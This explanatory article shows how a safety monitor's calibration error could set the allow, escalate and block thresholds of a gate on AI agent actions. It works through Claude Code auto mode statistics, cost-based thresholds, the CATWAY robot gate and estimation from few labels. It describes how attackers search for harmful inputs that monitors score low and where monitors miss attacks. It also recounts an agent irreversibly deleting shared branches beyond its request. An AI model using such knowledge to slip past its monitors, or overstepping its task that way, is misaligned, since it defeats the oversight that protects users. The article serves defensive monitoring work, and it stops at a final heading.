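# Using a safety monitor's calibration error to decide how often it escalates

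## What a safety monitor's score is and what calibration means

A safety monitor is a model or classifier that scores how likely an AI system's input, output or action is to be harmful. A second component, the gate, uses the score to decide whether to allow the case, block it, or escalate it to a human or model reviewer. Whoever deploys the monitor has to decide how often the gate escalates. Escalating too rarely lets through harmful cases that the monitor scored wrongly, while escalating too often leads reviewers to approve cases without reading them.

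### A gate on an agent's tool calls

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, acts through tool calls, which are commands that edit files, run programs or send data over a network. In its original mode, the agent asked the user before each risky call. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead of the user. Anthropic's log includes an example of what the classifier should catch. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

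The classifier works in two steps. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, gives a yes or no for each tool call. If it flags the call, the same model reasons at length and decides again. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full pipeline stopped 0.4%. But the second step also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. If it is blocked three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the system stops it and hands over to the human.

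So this gate allows, blocks and escalates, but it escalates based on a count of blocks, not on how certain the classifier is. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "escalation" more strictly than just asking someone, because the agent's execution stays suspended until the reviewer responds. A human reviewer does not guarantee more safety. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval request showed a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers caught the command 13.6% of the time and the classifier caught it 89% of the time.

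A yes or no from a language model rests on a number. The model computes a logit, an unnormalised score, for every token it might emit next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits of the two answer tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and normalise them into a probability of harm:

$$\hat p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

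With logits of 1 for "unsafe" and 4 for "safe", the score is 0.047. Other monitors produce the probability directly. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes one for chatbots that rereads the growing answer after each sentence, outputs a number between 0 and 1, and cuts the answer off once that number reaches a threshold. However, a number between 0 and 1 may not be a usable probability. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because those services' scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

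### The proposal

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes calibrated confidence reports as a possible trigger for more human oversight when a system has low confidence in its own performance. The same passage uses the term "meta calibration" for the possibility that people might make use of knowing that the confidence reports are themselves imperfect.

Applied to a gate, this means measuring how far the monitor's probabilities are from the truth and escalating more when the error is larger. Suppose a gate allows every case scored below 0.05, blocks every case above 0.80 and escalates the rest (the choice of thresholds should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is). If the operators find that the scores are off by 0.03 on average, they lower the first threshold to 0.02, and the cases between 0.02 and 0.05 now go to a reviewer. If they measure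 no error, they leave the thresholds unchanged. With this rule, nobody has to judge afresh how far to trust each new monitor, but the rule depends on what "off by 0.03" means.

### Calibration and its two errors

A monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies: of the cases scored 0.1, one in ten is harmful. Writing $Y=1$ for a harmful case,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every score } p.$$

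Calibration lets a gate treat scores as true probabilities. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that if a predictor is calibrated, acting as though its probabilities were true is the best policy among those that use only the predictor's output. The policy's average payoff also equals the expected payoff calculated from those probabilities. Both results hold on average over cases and don't guarantee anything about a single case.

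No finite record contains enough cases at each exact score to check the definition, so researchers group scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots, for each bin, the observed frequency against the mean score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal; a point above it marks a bin where harm is more common than the scores suggest. Two summary numbers go with the diagram. With $N$ cases in all, $n_b$ of them in bin $b$, mean score $\bar p_b$ and observed frequency of harm $\bar y_b$, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the maximum calibration error (MCE) are

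$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert, \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_b \lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert.$$

Suppose a company has labelled 10,000 past tool calls and finds the following.

| Score bin | Cases | Mean score | Harmful cases | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 9,000 | 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 700 | 0.10 | 140 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
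| 0.30 to 0.80 | 200 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.07 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.021. The MCE is 0.30, from the bin of scores above 0.80. The scores in that bin are too high, which causes some needless blocking. The main problem is in the first row, the scores below 0.05, although it has the smallest gap in the table. The scores imply 90 harmful calls among those 9,000, but there are 180, and the gate allows all of them. The MCE does not reflect this row. The ECE includes it, but would be the same if the scores were too high by the same amount instead of too low, because both formulas drop the sign of the gap.

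A large calibration gap may also leave decisions unchanged. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a single threshold works properly as long as the true risk is above the threshold value for cases scored above it and below that value for cases scored below it, even if the scores are otherwise poorly calibrated.

Published calibration errors can also mislead, because papers define the measure differently. The best-known definition, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), compares the model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer was right. Liu and colleagues use the same definition for safety monitors. A gate needs the probability of harm, so the definition above is the relevant one. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* also uses it, with a tumour as the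 event. The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose 1,000 cases are scored 0.02 for harm and 40 of them are harmful, while another 1,000 are scored 0.98 and all are harmful. The confidence version puts both groups in one bin at 98% confidence, and 1,960 of the 2,000 answers are right, which is also 98%. The calibration error is therefore zero, although harm among the low-scored cases is twice as common as their scores indicate.

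### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a monitor's scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their numerical values. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor can discriminate well without being well calibrated, and vice versa.

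Suppose 20 of 1,000 tool calls are harmful, and a gate allows any call scored below 0.05. Monitor A scores every call 0.02, the base rate. Its ECE is zero because exactly 2% of the calls are harmful, but the gate allows all 20 harmful calls. Flores and colleagues describe a similar weather forecast, which gives the same long-run average every day, as "perfectly calibrated but useless for guiding decisions".

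Monitor B gives each harmful call 0.04 and each harmless call 0.01. Its ranking is perfect, so any threshold between those two scores would separate the groups. But the scores are wrong as probabilities, and with a threshold of 0.05 the same 20 harmful calls go through. B's ECE is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.96 = 0.029.

The proposal lowers each threshold by the monitor's measured calibration error. B is an excellent monitor, and its threshold falls to 0.021, so its gate escalates all 20 harmful calls and nothing else. A is worthless, but its threshold does not change, so its gate stays as lax as before. Calibration error therefore cannot be the only measure of reliability used to decide how cautious the gate should be.

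Finite samples make this worse. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider cases whose true probabilities lie between one third and two thirds. If a predictor always answers 0.5, its ECE shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A predictor that reports each true probability exactly has an ECE of at least one third when each distinct score forms its own group, because almost every group then holds a single case, whose outcome is 0 or 1. Binning reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Hartline and colleagues show that under earlier calibration measures, constantly predicting the sample's average scores at least as well as any other set of predictions. They construct a measure without this flaw. A team that picked its monitor by lowest ECE could end up choosing one like Monitor A.

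A model with good discrimination can still flag too many cases if it is miscalibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart disease risk on the records of two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% risk threshold, the first model, which was well calibrated, selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the second, which overestimated risk, selected 206. If every case above the threshold went to a human reviewer, the second model would nearly double the reviewer's work.

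The common fix for miscalibration, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a single number, the temperature, which developers fit on labelled cases held out from training. At a temperature of 2, the earlier score of 0.047 becomes 0.18, and the ranking of cases does not change. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of one 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method assumes that the held-out cases and later cases come from the same distribution.

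### When new cases differ from old ones

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers fitted or calibrated a monitor and those it scores in use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines it as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The effect on a gate depends a good deal on what has changed.

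Covariate shift happens when the inputs change but the risk of each particular input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Covariate shift can make a monitor less calibrated because inputs with different risks can get the same score. Suppose that 80% of the tool calls scored 0.02 are web requests, which are never harmful, and 20% are deletions, of which one in ten is harmful. Then 2% of the calls with that score are harmful, which matches the score. If the agent moves to a project where half the calls with that score are deletions, 5% of the calls with that score are harmful, even though deletions are no more dangerous than before.

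Or harm itself may become more or less common, while harmful and harmless cases each look as they did before. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift, and many other authors label shift. If the rate of harm was $\pi_0$ when the developers calibrated the monitor and is $\pi$ now, Bayes' rule gives the corrected score $p'$, in a form equivalent to the one Flores and colleagues use:

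$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

When harm goes from 1% of cases to 10%, a score of 0.02 should become 0.18, well above the allow threshold of 0.05. The correction is exact, but it requires knowing the new rate and starting with calibrated scores.

An adversary who chooses the inputs can make a monitor's scores badly miscalibrated. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list adversarial classification among the settings where shift commonly arises, and Liu and colleagues describe jailbreak prompts, inputs written to get past a model's safeguards, as a significant shift from ordinary use. The attacker looks for harmful inputs that the monitor scores low, so among the attacker's own cases scored 0.02, the true frequency of harm can be 100%. No fixed correction works, because the attacker can search again after each repair. When the safety company Apollo Research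 tested auto mode with synthetic attacks designed to find its failures, the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, and a miss rate measured on ordinary traffic likewise doesn't show how often the classifier would miss attacks.

The definition of harm can also change, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift. For example, when an administrator adds a code repository to the trusted list in auto mode, uploading to it stops counting as harmful.

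Ordinary performance checks may not reveal any of this. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which calibration deteriorated under shift even where accuracy partly survived, so a monitor can keep giving mostly right answers while its probabilities become less reliable. Operators can measure calibration error only on past cases whose outcomes they know, but they need to set the gate's caution for the next case, which may be of a new kind or come from someone who has studied the monitor. The proposal therefore depends on how well calibration error on past cases indicates how cautious the gate should be on the next one.

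## Setting the allow, escalate and block thresholds from the costs of errors

To adjust a gate for its monitor's calibration error, we first need thresholds that would be right if the error were zero. The earlier example gave no reason for allowing calls scored below 0.05 and blocking calls scored above 0.80. Three-way decision theory, which covers choices between accepting, rejecting and deferring, derives both thresholds from how bad each kind of mistake is. It assumes that the monitor's scores are true probabilities of harm.

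### From three costs to two thresholds

Suppose the operator of a coding agent decides that allowing a harmful tool call costs 100, blocking a harmless one costs 5, and escalating any call costs 1. The unit is the price of one review. Correct decisions cost nothing, and for the moment the reviewer never errs, so an escalated call costs 1 and no more. If the probability of harm is $p$, the expected costs are:

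| Action | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 0 | $100p$ |
| Escalate | 1 | 1 | $1$ |
| Block | 0 | 5 | $5(1-p)$ |

The gate takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Allowing has a lower expected cost than escalating when $100p < 1$, and blocking has a lower expected cost than escalating when $5(1-p) < 1$. So the gate allows when the score $p$ is below 0.01, blocks when it is above 0.80 and escalates in between. At a score of 0.05, for instance, the gate escalates because a review costs 1, while allowing has an expected cost of 5 and blocking 4.75.

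An operator can also work backwards from an existing threshold to check whether it is right. Allowing every call below 0.05 is right only if a harmful call is as bad as 20 reviews. If the operator thinks losing a shared code branch is worse than that, the threshold is too high.

Write $a$ for the cost of allowing a harmful call, $b$ for the cost of blocking a harmless one and $r$ for the cost of a review. Then

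$$t_{\text{allow}} = \frac{r}{a}, \qquad t_{\text{block}} = 1 - \frac{r}{b}.$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $r$ | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

If harm becomes ten times as costly, the gate sends a reviewer some calls that it used to allow, but it doesn't block any more calls. Near the upper threshold the choice is between blocking and reviewing. Neither lets harm through if the reviewer is perfect, so the cost of harm, $a$, doesn't affect that threshold. The cost of a needless block, $b$, affects only the upper threshold, because near the lower one the choice is between allowing and reviewing, and neither blocks a harmless call. The cost of a review, $r$, moves both thresholds, and in the last row it is so high that the gate never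 escalates. The gate escalates some calls only if $r < ab/(a+b)$, which is 4.76 here. Above that value the gate has a single threshold, $b/(a+b)$.

The allow threshold of 0.01 is smaller than the calibration error of 0.021 in the earlier table of 10,000 tool calls. Subtracting the error from the threshold would make the threshold negative, so the gate would allow no calls.

### Chow's reject option and Yao's three regions

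The idea of assigning a cost to refusing to decide comes from character recognition. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) describes a machine that reads characters blurred by bad printing or device noise. It can reject a character instead of guessing, and it minimises expected risk under costs fixed in advance. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows that the error rate of an optimum system follows directly from its reject function, which gives how often it rejects at each threshold. An operator could in principle work out a gate's error rate this way without labelling any cases, provided the probabilities are right. They often aren't, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

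With two classes, a cost of 1 for either error and a rejection cost of $c$, Chow's thresholds are $c$ and $1-c$. This is the formula above with $a = b = 1$, and it leaves a middle region only when $c$ is below one half. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where the classifier decides below 0.2 and above 0.8 and rejects in between. As with a single threshold, a wrong score matters only when it puts a case on the wrong side of a threshold. In the running example, reporting 0.30 when the true risk is 0.60 adds no cost, but reporting 0.005 when the true risk is 0.03 leads to an expected loss of 3 where a review would have cost 1.

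Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, reached the general form through rough set theory, which groups together objects that share a description and so cannot be told apart. The theory's original rule accepts a group only if every member belongs to the category in question, rejects it only if none does, and places all other groups in a boundary region. A monitor's score bins are groups of this kind, and all four bins in the earlier table contain both harmful and harmless calls, so the original rule would place them all in the boundary region. Yao's decision-theoretic rough sets, which date from 1990, replace "every" and "none" with two probabilities computed from costs. *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, Yao's guide to this work, describes the two probabilities as a tolerance for incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection.

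In Yao's version all six entries of the cost table can differ. Let $a_1$, $e_1$ and $b_1$ be the costs of allowing, escalating and blocking a harmful case, and $a_0$, $e_0$ and $b_0$ the costs for a harmless one. Assume that $b_1 \le e_1 < a_1$ and $a_0 \le e_0 < b_0$, so that escalating is never better than the right decision and always better than the wrong one. Comparing expected costs two at a time, as Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, do step by step, gives

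$$t_{\text{allow}} = \frac{e_0 - a_0}{(e_0 - a_0) + (a_1 - e_1)}, \qquad t_{\text{block}} = \frac{b_0 - e_0}{(b_0 - e_0) + (e_1 - b_1)}.$$

The middle region exists when $t_{\text{allow}} < t_{\text{block}}$, which is the same as

$$(e_1 - b_1)(e_0 - a_0) < (a_1 - e_1)(b_0 - e_0).$$

The left side multiplies the extra cost of a review over the right decision in one kind of case by the corresponding extra cost in the other. The right side does the same with the amounts a review saves over the wrong decision. In the running example, the left side is 1 × 1 and the right side is 99 × 4, so the condition holds easily. When it holds, the single threshold for a gate that cannot escalate lies between the other two thresholds and is not used.

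Liu, Yao and Li consider an oil company that can drill, decline or commission further analysis. Suppose every field has a 35% chance of holding oil. For one type of field, the costs and revenues give thresholds of 0.17 and 0.40, so the company pays for more analysis. For another type, the thresholds are 0.62 and 0.65, so the company declines, and further analysis would hardly ever be worthwhile for fields of this type.

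The cost table is the weak point. Liu, Yao and Li call estimating losses a main difficulty in applying the theory. An alternative is to train the monitor to defer. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a model on examples labelled yes, no or "TBD", which means that the evidence is insufficient. The model was 82.6% accurate on 44,597 test cases. But whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the cost of a mistake, and a label fixes that judgement for every later user. Chandrasekaran keeps the thresholds outside the model, where each operator can set them to suit its own costs, but does not estimate the costs or derive thresholds.

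### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Doctors choose in a similar way between treating, not treating and testing first. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single treatment threshold with two for cases where an imperfect test is available. The doctor rules out the disease without testing if its probability is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and tests if it is in between. Both thresholds depend on the test's error rates.

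For the gate, let the reviewer stop a share $s$ of the harmful calls they see and wrongly stop a share $f$ of the harmless ones. Escalating then has an expected cost of $1 + 100(1-s)p + 5f(1-p)$, and the thresholds become

$$t_{\text{allow}} = \frac{1 + 5f}{100s + 5f}, \qquad t_{\text{block}} = \frac{5(1-f) - 1}{5(1-f) + 100(1-s)}.$$

If a reviewer never stops a harmless call but misses one harmful call in ten, the allow threshold rises only from 0.010 to 0.011, but the block threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.27. The block threshold falls because sending this reviewer a harmful call carries an expected loss of 10 on top of the review, twice the loss from a needless block. If the reviewer misses half of the harmful calls, the gate should escalate only between 0.02 and 0.07.

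If reviewers' catch rate is below 21%, no score justifies escalation at these error costs, and the best policy is to block every call that scores above 0.048 and allow the rest. Anthropic's paid testers had a catch rate of 13.6%. If reviewers did no better on escalated calls, escalating more often would make the gate less safe wherever the extra reviews replaced blocks.

### Coarse and fine scores

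Yao (2013), in *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions*, treats deferring a decision as a way to get more information. Quick, coarse early stages decide the easy cases, and slower, more detailed stages examine the rest, until the last stage must accept or reject. The total cost combines the cost of wrong results with the cost of the process. The scheme works well when the early stages decide most cases, but if most cases reach the last stage, sending every case straight there would have a lower total cost.

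A monitor's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated and still save reviewers no work. Suppose that, for the 10,000 tool calls in the earlier table, the gate sees only which of the four bins a call falls into and uses the observed frequency of harm in that bin as its probability. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated for the bins. In the lowest bin, 180 of 9,000 calls are harmful. Allowing them all costs 18,000 and reviewing them all costs 9,000, so the gate escalates the entire bin. The frequencies in the other three bins are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, all between the two thresholds, so the gate escalates those calls too.

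Suppose a finer score splits the lowest bin into a group of 8,000 calls, 8 of them harmful, and a group of 1,000 calls, 172 of them harmful. The gate can allow the first group at a cost of 800 and escalate the second at a cost of 1,000. The total cost for the bin drops from 9,000 to 1,800, although the gate's calibration and the costs per missed harmful call and per escalation haven't changed.

### CATWAY, a gate for robots

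*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies thresholds derived from the costs of errors to robots that receive their instructions through a language model. A gate executes each instruction, asks the person who gave it about it, or refuses it. Asking takes the place of escalation, but the question goes to that person rather than to an independent reviewer.

Derner distinguishes four conditions. A clear instruction has one permissible reading that the robot can carry out. An ambiguous one has several that lead to different actions, such as "Put a bolt in tray 1" where the robot has three types of bolt. An infeasible one needs something the robot lacks, and an unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority. The loss matrix is:

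| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers express a preference, as Derner says, and not an estimate of damage. Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2 because the person may insist. That is the price of one question plus a one-in-twenty chance of a loss of 20. Minimising expected loss gives a rule for each action. With probabilities $p_{cl}$, $p_{am}$, $p_{in}$ and $p_{un}$ for the four conditions, the robot executes if

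$$p_{cl} > 5p_{am} + 2p_{in} + 18p_{un},$$

refuses if $4p_{in} + 5p_{un} > 3$, and asks otherwise. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes below a 5.3% probability of danger and refuses above 60%. As in the tool-call example, a higher cost of unsafe execution turns executions into questions and leaves refusals alone.

The gate has the language model classify the instruction ten times, then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1 in one further answer. A logistic regression turns the ten classifications and three ratings into the probabilities. Derner fitted the regression on 432 labelled household instructions and tested it, without refitting, on 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for two new robots (an arm in a production cell and an indoor delivery robot), and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other authors. Three small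 models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B) each ran with and without a short reasoning step. The table gives the mean loss per instruction, averaged over these six configurations.

| Gate | Model answers per decision | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Vote alone, same loss rule | 10 | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| Conformal set rule | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
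| Top-probability threshold | 10 | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |

The conformal set rule acts when the data leave only one plausible condition, and the top-probability threshold acts when the most likely condition is probable enough. The unguarded agent writes a plan, and Derner reads the decision from the plan's first step. CATWAY had significantly lower losses than the baselines in the last three rows of the table in all 18 household comparisons (three baselines in six configurations), in 9 of 18 with the new robots and in 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. Its losses were never significantly higher, but those three baselines saw no labelled data. Outside the household, CATWAY did not differ significantly from the conformal rule or the top-probability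 threshold, which Derner had fitted on the same 432 instructions. Losses with the new robots are lower for every method, partly because the instructions were easier to classify.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any configuration, though the true rate could still be as high as 2.1% per configuration. Several simpler gates also executed none. The tests covered only decisions about text, with no robot moving, and nobody searched for instructions that would fool the gate. Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using a rule based only on calibration data, but drew up both the variants and the rule after seeing test results. The safety also reduced usefulness, as CATWAY executed 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the direct prompt.

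### Unanimous votes

The second row of the table hides a failure that matters for any gate that corrects for an unreliable monitor. Using the vote alone, Derner turned the number of answers $n_c$ for each condition into a probability by adding a small constant $\nu$ to every count:

$$\hat p_c = \frac{n_c + \nu}{10 + 4\nu}.$$

The constant $\nu$ is the calibration parameter. The more often the votes were wrong on the household instructions, the larger the fitted $\nu$ and the less each vote counts. If all ten answers are "clear", the clear condition gets a probability of $(10+\nu)/(10+4\nu)$ and each of the others gets $\nu/(10+4\nu)$. Substituting these into the rule for execution gives $10 + \nu > 25\nu$, so the robot executes only if $\nu < 5/12$, or about 0.417.

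On the household calibration data, between 74% and 98% of the votes were unanimous, depending on the configuration, meaning that the model gave the same answer every time. The probabilities therefore take barely more than four distinct values, one for each condition the model can name, and the allow, escalate and block regions in effect assign a fixed action to each answer. Calibration then determines only whether a unanimous "clear" leads to execution or to a question.

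For Gemma without reasoning, the fitted value was 0.447. At that value, a unanimous "clear" vote means the instruction has a 0.886 probability of being clear, and the gate asks. For GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, the fitted value was 0.398, which raises the probability to 0.897, and the gate executes. A difference of about 0.01 in probability therefore determines whether the gate acts on unanimous "clear" votes or questions every clear instruction. The gate also asks for Claude Haiku without reasoning, which had a fitted value of 0.562.

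This caution was defensible in the household. Of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes on the test instructions, 38 were wrong, and asking about all 199 instructions led to about the same loss as executing them. With the new robots, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, but the frozen gate still asked. Its mean loss was 0.271, compared with 0.094 for simply prompting the same model. On TRUST-NAV, the vote-only gates for Gemma and Haiku each lost 0.49 per instruction, while CATWAY lost 0.09 with Gemma and 0.13 with Haiku.

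Measured unreliability therefore raised the level of caution, as the proposal asks, but it did so all at once, and the measurement came from a domain that the robot had left. The result also depended partly on chance. When Derner refitted $\nu$ on resampled household data, Gemma landed on the asking side in 51% of the resamples, Haiku in 97% and Luna in 41%. The three configurations with reasoning never did.

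The problem gets worse as the cost of unsafe execution rises. If that cost is $u$ instead of 20, the limit on $\nu$ becomes $10/(u+4)$, which is 0.096 when $u = 100$. The tool-call gate has the same problem. With two conditions and $\nu = 0.5$, ten unanimous "harmless" votes still leave a 0.045 probability of harm, which is above the allow threshold of 0.01. The monitor would have to vote at least 50 times before the gate could allow anything.

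Adding the three graded ratings removed the all-or-nothing behaviour, because instructions with the same unanimous vote can now get different probabilities. With the new robots, CATWAY executed between 89% and 100% of the unanimous "clear" votes in each configuration. For gates that have only the vote, Derner suggests tracking how often people confirm a questioned instruction unchanged. A rising share would suggest that the gate has become too cautious. Counting confirmations requires no labels, but nobody has yet tested this signal in use.

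## Estimating a monitor's calibration error from few labelled cases

In Derner's robot study, the fitted constant could fall above or below the limit, depending on which household instructions were in the sample. Any calibration error computed from labelled cases also depends on the sample, and labels are scarce because someone has to examine each case.

To estimate the error, operators draw a random sample from the traffic the gate will handle and have reviewers label each case as harmful or harmless. They compute the binned error from these labels, then calculate an upper confidence bound on how large the true error could be, given how few cases they have. The gate should use this bound instead of the estimate. If 20 labelled calls to a new tool are all harmless, the estimated rate of harm is zero, but a true rate of 10% would produce the same result about one time in eight.

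### Why binned estimates are biased

The ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bins don't cancel. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor gives 25 calls a score of 0.20. Five of them should be harmful, but a sample might easily contain three or seven, a gap of 0.08 either way. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.06 in a bin of 25 such calls, and about 0.006 in a bin of 2,500.

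Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They generated scores that resembled a real image classifier's, drew the outcomes so that calibration was perfect, and computed the ECE on samples of 200 cases with 15 bins. The ECE was consistently well above zero. They also found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. A gate that escalates more as the measured ECE rises would therefore escalate too often for a well-calibrated monitor with a small sample. The extra escalation is cautious, but its amount depends little on the monitor.

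Using fewer bins reduces this problem, but errors in opposite directions cancel within a wide bin. For example, the lowest bin of the tool-call table was split earlier into 8,000 calls with a 0.1% rate of harm and 1,000 calls with a 17.2% rate. If the monitor scored the first group 0.006 and the second 0.042, the first group's scores would be slightly too high and the second group's far too low. The ECE for the whole table would be 0.021 with one bin for all 9,000 calls and 0.029 with a separate bin for each group, even though the scores and labels are the same.

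*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls the two problems statistical bias and binning bias. Using more bins increases statistical bias and usually reduces binning bias, so the best number of bins grows with the sample, as Roelofs and colleagues found. They also found that bins with equal numbers of cases give less bias than bins of equal width. Their estimator uses the largest number of bins, each with the same number of cases, for which the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. An older method estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. Both are more accurate than the standard ECE, but neither makes up for having too few labelled cases. In a simulation with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 labelled cases. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could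 be detected reliably.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even in a very simple setting. Their method doesn't use bins. It trains a second model, a recalibrator, to predict the outcome from the monitor's score. For each case the recalibrator has not seen, the method subtracts the score from the outcome (1 or 0) and reverses the sign if the recalibrator would have lowered the score. The estimate is the average of these numbers. If the recalibrator always moves scores in the right direction, the estimate equals the true calibration error in expectation, and each move in the wrong direction makes it smaller. The estimate is therefore a lower bound in expectation, which is useful for showing that a monitor is miscalibrated, but a cautious gate needs an upper bound.

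Adding the width of the widest bin to the binned error gives an upper bound on how far the scores are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) presents this sum as a rigorous alternative to the usual ECE. In the table of tool calls, the widest bin runs from 0.30 to 0.80, so the bound is 0.521, which is too loose to be useful. A hundred bins of width 0.01 would add only 0.01, but they would need far more labels. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, which *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) quantifies for a version of ECE that squares the gaps.

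### Errors near a threshold

Even a perfectly measured ECE may be a poor guide to the gate's decisions, because it averages over all traffic. With the costs used earlier (100 for a missed harmful call, 1 for a review), the gate allows calls that score below 0.01. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls score just under that, with a mean of 0.008, and five of them are harmful. Allowing them costs 500, while reviewing them would cost 100. Yet this group adds only about 0.0004 to the ECE.

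*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests the maximum calibration error for risk-averse uses, since an average can hide large errors. But the largest gap may be in a bin that doesn't matter much for safety, as in the tool-call table. In a small sample, the largest gap also tends to be in the bin with the fewest cases.

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue that the ECE is a sound guide to decisions but can't be estimated from data in many practical settings. Their alternative, Cutoff Calibration Error, measures calibration over intervals of scores. It is also a sound guide to decisions, and it can be estimated from data. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, which operators can test against a fixed tolerance using a finite sample. For a gate, the natural interval to check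 is the range of scores it allows, or a narrow band just below the allow threshold.

The direction of the error also matters, because only scores that are too low let harmful calls through. These account for 0.016 of the ECE of 0.021 in the table, and scores that are too high account for the other 0.005. It makes sense to estimate the part from low scores separately, which the method of Berta and colleagues can also do. Operators can simplify further by directly measuring the rate of harm among allowed calls, since they don't need a calibration error to decide whether that rate is low enough.

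### How much a clean sample proves

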